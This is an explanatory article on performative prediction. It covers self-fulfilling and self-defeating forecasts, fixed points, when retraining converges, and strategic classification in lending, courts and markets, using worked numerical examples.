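# Predictions that change the behaviour they forecast in courts, markets and other adversarial institutions

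## How can a prediction change what it predicts?

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it is about. The standard example is bank lending. A bank runs an applicant's financial history through a scoring model, which estimates the chance of default at, say, 10 per cent. This is high for the bank, so it charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The larger monthly payments leave the borrower with less money to cover a lost shift or a broken car, and the chance of default rises to perhaps 14 per cent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, introduces the subject with this case.

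The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. A person who says "I apologise" is making an apology, not describing one, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the machine-learning term back to utterances of that kind. The term entered machine learning only in 2020, but economists and sociologists had been arguing since the 1920s about predictions that change what they predict.

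The bank's feedback loop is real for some loans but may be close to nothing for others. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, studied adjustable-rate mortgages whose payments had dropped sharply along with interest rates. They found that halving the required payment cut the delinquency hazard (the rate at which borrowers fall behind) by about 55 per cent. A large Mexican bank randomly assigned first-time credit card borrowers to one of four reduced interest rates and one of two higher minimum payments. These variations had little impact on default, according to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The most likely explanation is that changing card terms affects a household's monthly cash much less than halving a mortgage payment does.

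A self-fulfilling prediction makes the outcome it predicts more likely, and a self-defeating prediction makes it less likely. Either kind can be accurate or inaccurate. In the invented numbers above, the forecast of a 10 per cent chance of default was self-fulfilling but inaccurate, because it raised the true chance to 14 per cent.

The older phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent but rumoured not to be. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined the prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that provokes behaviour which then makes it true. In a footnote, he called the opposite, self-defeating case a "suicidal prophecy". His main interest was race. White trade unionists excluded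 Black workers, saying that they broke strikes. The excluded workers often had little choice but to take strikebreakers' jobs, which the unionists then cited as proof. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had let Black workers in.

Merton's definition requires the original belief to be false, which is often impossible to establish. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It may be impossible to tell whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, so Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. That is also the right test for credit scores and court forecasts, but it is hard to run, since the record is the same whether a forecast came true because it was right or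 because people acted on it.

### Four channels

A prediction changes an outcome most directly when a decision-maker acts on it, as with the bank that raises its rate. Some American school districts estimate each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low estimates. If the help works, the forecast turns out wrong, as intended. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. When one flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays out of hospital. When the other gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, which makes the model look highly accurate when checked against the death records.

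The person predicted can also adapt. Loan applicants who learn what a scoring model uses can change their payment patterns to suit it, and a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra care can exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. This is a strategic response, a change of behaviour made to get a better prediction or decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues think it is harder to deal with than the interest-rate problem. A bank can include the effect of the interest rate in its forecast by having its model estimate the chance of default at each rate, but it has no comparable way to estimate what customers will do once they understand the model. Not all adaptation is trickery, since someone who starts paying bills on time to raise a score may well have become a safer borrower.

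Sometimes the people who react to a forecast are third parties, rather than its subject or the decision-maker. Merton's depositors are one example, and traders who adopt a pricing model and thereby move the prices it describes are another. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, follows the market-implied probability that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June 2024. The probability fell from roughly 50 per cent to 19.4 per cent in a day after a high inflation figure that April. Traders, firms and journalists used such probabilities to reprice risks and revise their accounts of policy. This is good evidence that outsiders act on forecasts, but not that the forecast moved the Federal Reserve. A forecast's effect is even harder to isolate in elections, because donors and the media respond to polls, party data and market prices at the same time.

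In the remaining channel, a prediction changes which data are recorded without changing how any individual behaves. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so it trains its next model only on people the last one approved. Prices can filter the data in the same way. In the stylised lending market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers, who have better options, while the chance of default at any given risk score stays the same. Under the paper's formulas, half of all borrowers default when risk scores are spread evenly, and the default rate rises to about 58 per cent as the high-risk group grows towards its maximum share.

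### Can a public forecast be correct?

If people react to forecasts, it is not obvious that a published forecast can ever be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, because any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with his argument. The forecaster can try to allow for the reaction, but people then react to the corrected forecast, which needs correcting again. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to one of their critics, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later traced the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible to this infinite regress.

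Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern in 1954. They distinguished a private prediction, which nobody affected by it hears, from a public one, and asked whether any public prediction could equal the outcome it causes. The response function, R, gives the true probability of the outcome for each probability q that a forecaster might announce.

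1. Mark the announced probability along the bottom of the square, from 0 to 1, and the true probability, after people have reacted, up the side.
2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. On this line the announced and true probabilities are equal.
3. Draw R from left to right. At the left edge it must start on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. At the right edge it must end on or below the diagonal, because no probability is above 1.
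4. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it cannot get from one side to the other without meeting the diagonal. At the meeting point R(q) = q.

A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. For a single quantity, the proof that one exists uses the intermediate value theorem from elementary calculus. For several quantities, it uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea.

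Simon's election shows how this resolves the regress. He worked with vote shares, but a probability of winning behaves the same way. Suppose that candidate A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning if nobody published a forecast, and that a confident forecast in either direction keeps the favourite's supporters at home. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for such complacent voters, which here becomes R(q) = 0.8 − 1.2(q − 0.5)².

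| Announced chance that A wins | True chance after voters react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 69% | 76% |
| 73.4% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% |

A pollster who publishes the private figure of 80 per cent is wrong, since the true chance drops to 69. Publishing 69 is wrong too, because the supporters wake up and the chance returns to 76. Further corrections give 72 and then 74, each step smaller than the one before, but the pollster has no need to go through them. Solving R(q) = q gives 73.4 per cent at once, and that forecast comes true. (Corrections do not always shrink like this, and the theory of retraining deals with when they do.)

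A bandwagon, in which voters drift towards the predicted winner, works differently. If the true chance ends up halfway between the announced figure and a private figure of 60 per cent, announcing 80 produces 70. An exaggerated forecast therefore makes itself partly true, but only a forecast of 60 is fully correct. Real effects are probably much weaker than in either example. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, drew on a review of research on election polls and early broadcasts of results. The review found no evidence of a large net effect on who won, but some evidence of several small ones.

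The theorem assumes that the forecaster could predict correctly in private, which Grunberg and Modigliani concluded was the serious difficulty. It also shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. The existence result also doesn't hold in every richer model. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

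*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics object to the continuity assumption because they think social reactions are so seldom smooth that the theorem rarely applies. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this objection by letting the forecaster randomise and by requiring calibration, which means, for example, that about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent forecast should happen. He proves that an algorithm can efficiently find such forecasts from observed outcomes, however abruptly people respond. This is a much stronger answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 result, which showed that a forecast exists but not how to find it.

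But Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts can be nearly worthless. In an extreme bandwagon, for example, the true chance always becomes whatever the forecaster announces. Forecasts of 50 per cent and 100 per cent would then both be correct, even though the first leaves the result a coin toss and the second makes it certain. Being right after the fact is therefore a poor standard for a forecast that has influence, because both forecasts meet it.

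Two ideas from 1970s economics apply to the same problem. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Credit scores can become less reliable in this way once applicants start trying to raise them. Goodhart's law covers only part of performative prediction, however. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers who jam a road by all taking the route with the shortest predicted time, though none of them is manipulating anything. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that relationships in past data are a poor guide to how people will behave under a new policy, because they reflect behaviour under the old one. A bank's repayment records from one lending rule may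 therefore mislead it about the effects of another, even if its model fits those records perfectly.

### Adversarial institutions

An adversarial institution is a setting with rules in which people with opposed interests can act on a forecast, such as a court, a market or a tax authority. Weather forecasting is near the opposite extreme. Merton remarked that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Similarly, a rain forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas but not whether it rains, and practically everyone who reads it wants it to be right.

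Feedback alone does not make an institution adversarial. The drivers who jam the recommended road all want an accurate forecast, and a school and its pupils both want the pupils to graduate. By contrast, when a tax authority scores returns for hidden income and audits those above a cut-off, an evader wants a low score and has reason to find out what produces one. Once enough evaders do, the authority has reason to change the scoring, which gives evaders reason to study the new version.

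In a lawsuit, both sides can act on the same forecast. Suppose it gives the claimant a 70 per cent chance of winning. The claimant may hold out for a larger settlement, while the defendant may agree to pay, hire better lawyers or try to get the case moved to another judge. If the case goes to trial, the claimant's actual chance of winning depends on which side responded more effectively. If it settles, there is no verdict to add to the data used for later forecasts.

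The 1954 argument is harder to apply when people gain by beating the forecast. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon treated the response function as a curve that a forecaster could in principle know, but such people have a motive to hide how they will respond, and to respond differently once the forecaster has worked it out. Their responses are also likely to jump, since laws and administrative rules are full of cut-offs. A curve with a jump can pass from one side of the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, to the other without touching it.

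## When does retraining on changed behaviour settle down?

Few institutions know their own response function, so a bank whose default forecasts have gone wrong usually retrains its model rather than solving for a fixed point. It fits the model again on recent loans, puts the new version into use, and repeats this some months later. However, the recent loans reflect the old model's decisions, and the new model may change borrowers' behaviour again.

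Whether retraining settles down depends on how steep the response function is near the fixed point. The pollster facing complacent voters was retraining on a small scale, and the corrections shrank as the forecast went from 80 per cent to 69, 76, 72 and then 74. Near the fixed point in that example, announcing one point more lowers candidate A's true chance by 0.56 points, so each miss is a little over half the size of the last. If the voters are more complacent, so that the 1.2 in R(q) = 0.8 − 1.2(q − 0.5)² becomes 3, a correct forecast still exists, at 69.1 per cent. But announcing one point more near that forecast lowers the true chance by 1.14 points, so small misses grow. A pollster who starts at 80 and keeps publishing the latest true figure gets 53, then 80, then 53 again, and ends up swinging between about 54 and 80 indefinitely.

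*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when the same retraining process settles for models with any number of parameters. It founded the machine-learning literature on the subject, and much of the work since then is an attempt to relax its assumptions. A later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner has a similar title.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights that a credit score gives to income and existing debts. The bank's choice of θ affects who applies, what they report about themselves, and whether they repay. D(θ) is the resulting distribution of data. The distribution map is the rule that assigns a D(θ) to every θ, and it corresponds to the response function for a single forecast. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map never changes, so the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever the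 bank uses it.

A loss function measures how badly the model does on each case. With squared error, a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Retraining, which the paper calls repeated risk minimisation, varies only the first. It takes the current model's data as given and picks whichever model fits them best:

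next θ = the θ′ with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, which means that no other model does better on the data that the stable model produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that it produces itself.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A bank can check stability by refitting its model on the latest data and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how borrowers would have behaved under every other model it might have used.

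### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each flip the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The two cases are mirror images, so take X = +1. The model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is

0.5 + μ + εθ

where μ is the base effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the feedback.

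Suppose that μ and ε are both 0.2. A model with θ = 0 forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads, but heads come up 70 per cent of the time. Refitting to those flips gives θ = 0.2 and a forecast of 0.7, which raises the true chance to 0.74. The next two rounds give θ = 0.24 and θ = 0.248, and the sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 0.75. Each round cuts the distance from this limit to a fifth of its previous value, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

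The optimal model, however, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. It forecasts 0.833 when the true chance is 0.767, but its expected squared error is still lower than the stable model's. This is possible because this error has two parts. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the coin's randomness contributes p(1 − p), and misstating the chance adds (q − p)².

| Model | Forecast | True chance | Randomness of the coin | Cost of misstatement | Total error |
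|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.333) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

Exaggeration costs 0.0044. But it also makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to forecast, which saves 0.0086. Retraining never finds this saving because it treats the coin's bias as given. (A forecaster whose pay depends on a scoring rule has the same reason to exaggerate.)

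If the feedback is instead −0.2, a higher forecast of heads makes heads less likely. Retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664, approaching 0.167 from alternate sides. The optimum is 0.143, where the model forecasts a 0.643 chance of heads and the true chance is 0.671. Understating the chance helps because a higher forecast would move the true chance closer to 0.5, making the outcome harder to predict. The improvement is tiny, with an error of 0.2214 at the optimum compared with 0.2222 at 0.167.

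### The convergence condition

The general theorem depends on three constants. One of them, sensitivity (ε), limits how far the data can move when the model changes. This movement is measured by the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which treats each dataset as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves. If a new credit model led every applicant to close one credit line and changed nothing else, the distance between the old and new datasets would be 1. If only half the applicants did so, it would be 0.5. The map from models to data has sensitivity ε if, for any two models, the distance between their datasets is never more than ε times the distance between their parameters.

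Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The slope matters because fitting a model means moving its parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Strong convexity, γ, requires the loss to be bowl-shaped when plotted against the parameters, and to curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and a small change in slope moves that point only a little.

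Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The argument goes as follows.

1. Take two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Because of the limit on sensitivity, their data are at most εd apart.
2. Because of smoothness, the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd.
3. Changing the slope of a bowl by that amount moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. So after one round of retraining, the two models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart.
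4. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. One of the two can be the stable model, which retraining leaves where it is, so the other must move towards it.

Mathematicians call a step of this kind a contraction, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to a single fixed point. Later papers write ρ for the ratio εβ/γ, which also sets a minimum speed of convergence. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least a thousand. At ρ = 0.99, the same reduction can take nearly 700 rounds, or nearly 700 years for an institution that retrains once a year.

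Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is broken. Suppose the loss is a straight line, βyθ, instead of a bowl, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. A sloping line is lowest at one end, however gentle the slope. From any start except 0, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, even if the feedback is tiny. A kink in the loss, which breaks the smoothness assumption, can cause a similar endless swing.

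Retraining fails in a different way when feedback is too strong. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome always equals 1 + εθ, so γ/β is 1. At ε = 1, no stable model exists, and retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. At ε = 2, a stable model exists at −1, but retraining from 0 moves away from it, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

The case closest to an adversarial institution is one where a small change in the model can make the data jump. Suppose the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower. An opponent who always did the opposite of what the forecast implied would produce these data. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, and no single model is stable. A jump can also occur without hostility, as when a school gives effective extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls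 below a cut-off.

Neural networks break the assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped, since their loss has many dips when plotted against the network's weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by stating the conditions in terms of predictions, because squared error is bowl-shaped in the forecast even if it isn't in the weights. But they need a stricter assumption about how people react, under which no model can eliminate a type of case that occurs under another model. That may be reasonable for loan applications, but it is doubtful for litigation, where a bad forecast can stop people from bringing a whole class of claims.

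### A lending simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on simulated lending. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, about 45 per cent of them defaults, and trained a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) to predict default from ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but incurred a penalty that rose with the square of the change. The best response was to shift each of the three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. These changes did not affect whether the applicant defaulted, as is usual in models of strategic classification.

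Retraining settled within a few rounds at small values of ε but did not settle at large ones. In a version with only two features, the model settled close to the optimum when feedback was small and oscillated when it was large. The researchers also tried gradient descent, a slower method that takes one small step towards a better fit each round. It also settled at small values of ε, even though none of the values met the theoretical condition for that method. This suggests that the conditions are cautious. They guarantee convergence for every problem with the given constants, so a particular problem may settle well outside them.

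The simulation combined real loan records with made-up reactions. It assumed that every applicant knew the model's weights and responded by the same smooth formula, so it is a check on the mathematics and provides little evidence about whether a real lender's models would settle.

### Settling on the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues show that, under further conditions, stable and optimal models lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. When this bound is small, a bank that retrains until nothing changes will end up with a nearly optimal model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L can be so large that the bound covers every model under consideration, and that the stable model can be the worst of them.

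In one example, a model with parameter θ produces data z that always equal εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so θ converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. When ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² in the risk is negative, so the risk is highest at θ = 0. Between these two thresholds, retraining therefore always converges to the model with the highest risk. The gap between that risk and the lowest achievable risk grows without limit as the range of allowed models widens.

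The same thing can happen in the coin example with ordinary squared error. If there is no base effect (μ = 0), the feedback is 0.8, and θ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the true chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.8θ.

| θ | Forecast | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

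The first model is overconfident, since it forecasts heads with certainty but heads comes up only 90 per cent of the time. Retraining lowers the forecast to 0.9, which makes the coin less predictable. Each later correction is just as sensible given the available data, but increases the forecaster's actual error. The process stops when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which side will come up.

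Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated back and cannot tell how they would fare elsewhere. If sensitivity is below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the data respond to the model in a suitably regular way, performative risk is bowl-shaped and standard methods can find the optimum. For some simple kinds of response, this holds however strong the feedback is. Miller and colleagues recommend that the institution first estimate how people respond, then choose the model that does best once that response is included. The estimate is the hard part, because the institution must measure its own influence.

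### When the feedback is strong

A stable model may still exist past the threshold ρ = 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that there is at least one if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, though perhaps with flat stretches), the range of models is bounded and the data respond without jumps. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. An efficient method for computing such equilibria is unlikely to exist, so a cleverer search is unlikely to fix the failure of retraining past the threshold.

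An institution can force convergence by penalising large predictions, a technique called regularisation. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the case where the average outcome is a fixed signal plus β times the current prediction, with β now standing for the strength of the feedback. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. With a penalty of size δ, each round of retraining gives

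next prediction = (signal + β × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

Retraining with this penalty converges whenever β, ignoring its sign, is less than 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is, but it also makes the forecast less accurate. In the earlier runaway case, where the outcome was 1 + 2θ, adding a penalty of δ = 3 makes retraining settle at θ = 0.5, but the resulting outcome is 2, four times the forecast.

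If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the final predictions are proportional to quality, so they still rank the videos correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for a platform, but a bank setting interest rates or a lawyer valuing a claim needs the actual number. Hardt also shows that if some items respond more strongly than others, each prediction is scaled by its own factor, which can change the ranking. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that heavy regularisation can remove the equilibria worth finding.

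The other way past the threshold is to allow more than one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a result that needs no assumption about how people respond. It uses regret, a concept from online learning, the study of algorithms that update as data arrive. Regret is the learner's total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero.

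Suppose an institution runs such an algorithm for T rounds and keeps all T models. For each later prediction, it picks one of them at random, with equal chances. Farina and Perdomo show that this mixture is stable to within the regret per round, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, switching to any single fixed model would lower the expected loss by no more than that amount.

The proof is short because no-regret guarantees already allow for an opponent who looks at the current model and then picks the worst possible data for it. They therefore cover people's reactions to the model, even strong, abrupt or hostile ones. The remaining assumptions are that the learner's losses have an upper limit and that its algorithm has the no-regret property, which standard algorithms have when the loss is convex. For gradient descent, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, or roughly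 1/T if the losses are strongly convex.

Against the contrarian opponent, retraining on the latest data alone made the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. If the forecaster instead fits each new model to all the data so far, starting from a forecast of 0, the forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and approach 0.5. The mixture of these models becomes stable, and in this case also optimal. But its squared error is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50 per cent, so the process settles on a forecast that is not useful against this opponent.

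The same reasoning applies to several forecasters whose models affect one another's data. Earlier results required the squares of their ρ values to add up to less than 1, a condition that four lenders with ρ = 0.5 each would fail. Farina and Perdomo require only that each forecaster runs a no-regret algorithm. They also cover people who react to the whole history of models, as opponents in court or in a market would, but the guarantee is then only that no fixed model would have had a clearly lower average loss on the same sequence of data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study a world that also drifts for reasons unconnected with the model. The stable model then changes over time, and they work out when retraining can keep up with it.

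The number of models an institution must deploy is a practical obstacle. At the 1/√T rate, cutting the shortfall tenfold takes a hundred times as many deployments, and even a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/α), where d is the number of parameters and α is the shortfall the institution will accept. They also prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. This many deployments is feasible for a credit score with ten weights but impractical for a network with millions. Under the original smoothness and strong convexity assumptions, and with ρ at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model, so the institution can stop randomising. If the loss is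 not convex, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist.

### What a stable model can still get wrong

The coin with strong feedback shows that a stable model need not have low error. Calibration does not guarantee low error either. Perdomo proves that forecasts which pass a sufficiently demanding calibration test are automatically stable under squared error. The constant forecast of 50 per cent in the extreme bandwagon is therefore stable, although no forecast has a larger error. A company selling a product that always predicted 50 per cent for court rulings could truthfully say that its forecasts match the results and that retraining no longer changes them. Researchers do not yet know what conditions would make stable models optimal as well.

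Stability does not make a model fair, either. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the usual techniques for making models fairer can fail once the data respond to the model, and can stop retraining from settling. They propose alternatives intended to achieve both fairness and stability. With the mixtures that work under strong feedback, two identical loan applicants may also get different scores depending on which model the bank randomly draws. A bank might defend this as necessary for a stable system, but a court would find it harder to justify.

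A model can be stable, or even optimal, without making people better off. Suppose that one lending model leads to interest rates at which 20 per cent of borrowers default, another leads to rates at which 95 per cent default, and each forecasts its own default rate correctly. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, because near-certain outcomes are easier to forecast. The second model is therefore better on performative risk alone, even though almost all its borrowers default. The framework allows other loss functions, including ones that reward good outcomes directly, but the institution has to choose one.

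## What happens when people try to defeat the prediction?

The theory of retraining takes people's reactions as given and examines whether a model can keep up with them. Strategic classification derives those reactions from what people want. It assumes that each person wants a favourable decision and will spend money or effort to get it, as long as the decision is worth more to them than what they spend. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) described this as a game between a "Jury", such as a university or a lender, and a "Contestant" whom it judges.

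In one example, a university learns that children from homes with many books do better at school. If it selects students by the number of books at home, parents can buy "an attic full of unread books" before their children apply.

1. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts some combinations of features and rejects the rest.
2. The Contestant sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost.
3. The Jury applies the rule to the changed features. Its decision is correct if it matches what the original features deserved.

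The Jury commits to a rule first and the Contestant then responds, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The Jury's best rule is the one that is most accurate after the Contestant has responded, and it can differ considerably from the best rule for people who never respond.

### A lender's cut-off

Suppose a loan approval is worth $50 to each applicant and raising a credit score by one point costs $1. Points bought this way don't make repayment more likely. The lender wants to approve everyone whose score before any such spending is at least 600.

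If the lender sets its cut-off at 600, everyone with a true score between 550 and 600 pays to reach it. The lender therefore does better with a cut-off of 650. People with true scores below 600 would have to spend more than $50 to reach it, so they don't try, and the lender approves exactly the people it wanted. But someone with a true score of 610 now has to spend $40 to get a loan they deserved anyway.

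The table assumes one applicant at each point of the scale. Its last row uses an idea from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), which extends the game to published rules that approve people with some probability.

| Rule | Bad risks approved | Good risks rejected | Spent by bad risks | Spent by good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 600 | 50 | 0 | $1,250 | $0 |
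| Cut-off at 625 | 25 | 0 | about $940 | about $310 |
| Cut-off at 650 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,250 |
| Chance of approval rises from 0 at 575 to 100% at 625 | about 6 | about 6 | $0 | $0 |

Total spending is the same at all three cut-offs, but raising the cut-off shifts it from people who should not get loans to people who should. The cut-off of 650 is also stable. Nobody applies with a score between 600 and 650, because everyone whose true score is in that range has paid to reach 650, so the lender sees no reason in its records to change the cut-off. If it lowered the cut-off to 620 to help these applicants, people with true scores as low as 570 would start paying to reach it. The good risks therefore go on spending $1,250 to prove that they are good risks.

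The probabilistic rule avoids this waste. Each extra point costs $1 and raises the chance of a $50 benefit by 2 percentage points, which is also worth $1, so nobody gains by buying points. But the lender makes about 12 mistakes among the applicants closest to 600, and two people with the same score can get different decisions.

The best cut-off is easy to find when the decision depends on a single score. With many features, the difficulty of finding the best rule depends on the cost of changing them. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for cases where the cost is the price of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it is probably hard even to find a rule that the Jury could not improve by changing its decision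 on a single type of applicant. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, though they had to estimate the cost of each change to a spammer themselves.

### Who pays for a robust rule?

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that a qualified person must incur to be accepted. It proves that the lender's dilemma is general. Under mild assumptions about costs, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also places a larger burden on qualified people. Among the rules worth considering, the most accurate one, which most research had aimed for, imposes the largest burden.

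An institution can reach an equilibrium without going that far. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's choice is the best reply to the other's, and neither commits first. At a cut-off of 625, half the applicants who bunch there are good risks. A lender that minds both kinds of mistake equally has no reason to turn them away, and the same is true of any cut-off from 625 to 650. Milli and colleagues prove that such a range exists more generally, and they recommend that institutions consider its lower end because the burden is smaller there.

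The burden can also fall unequally. If one group of applicants has to pay $2 a point, its members can afford only 25 points. With the cut-off at 650, those with true scores between 600 and 625 get no loan even though they are good risks, and those between 625 and 650 pay twice as much as other people with the same score. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap between groups widens as the cut-off rises, whether a group faces higher costs or its qualified members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, they found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They observed that difference in the data but assumed the cost of raising a score, so their estimates of the resulting burden are only illustrative.

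One group can face higher costs to get approved even when a rule approves both groups at similar rates. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) simulated a case in which changing the same feature cost African-American people twice as much as white people. A rule that selected both groups at nearly equal rates still left African-American people with higher costs. A rule designed to equalise the costs nearly closed the gap.

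### Gaming and real improvement

The lender raised its cut-off because the bought points did not make applicants more likely to repay. If applicants instead gained points by paying down debt, and this made them correspondingly more likely to repay, someone who climbed from 560 to 600 would deserve a loan, and the lender could leave the cut-off at 600. If each new point raised an applicant's true score by only half a point, the right cut-off would be 625, because an applicant who started at 575 and bought 50 points would have a true score of exactly 600.

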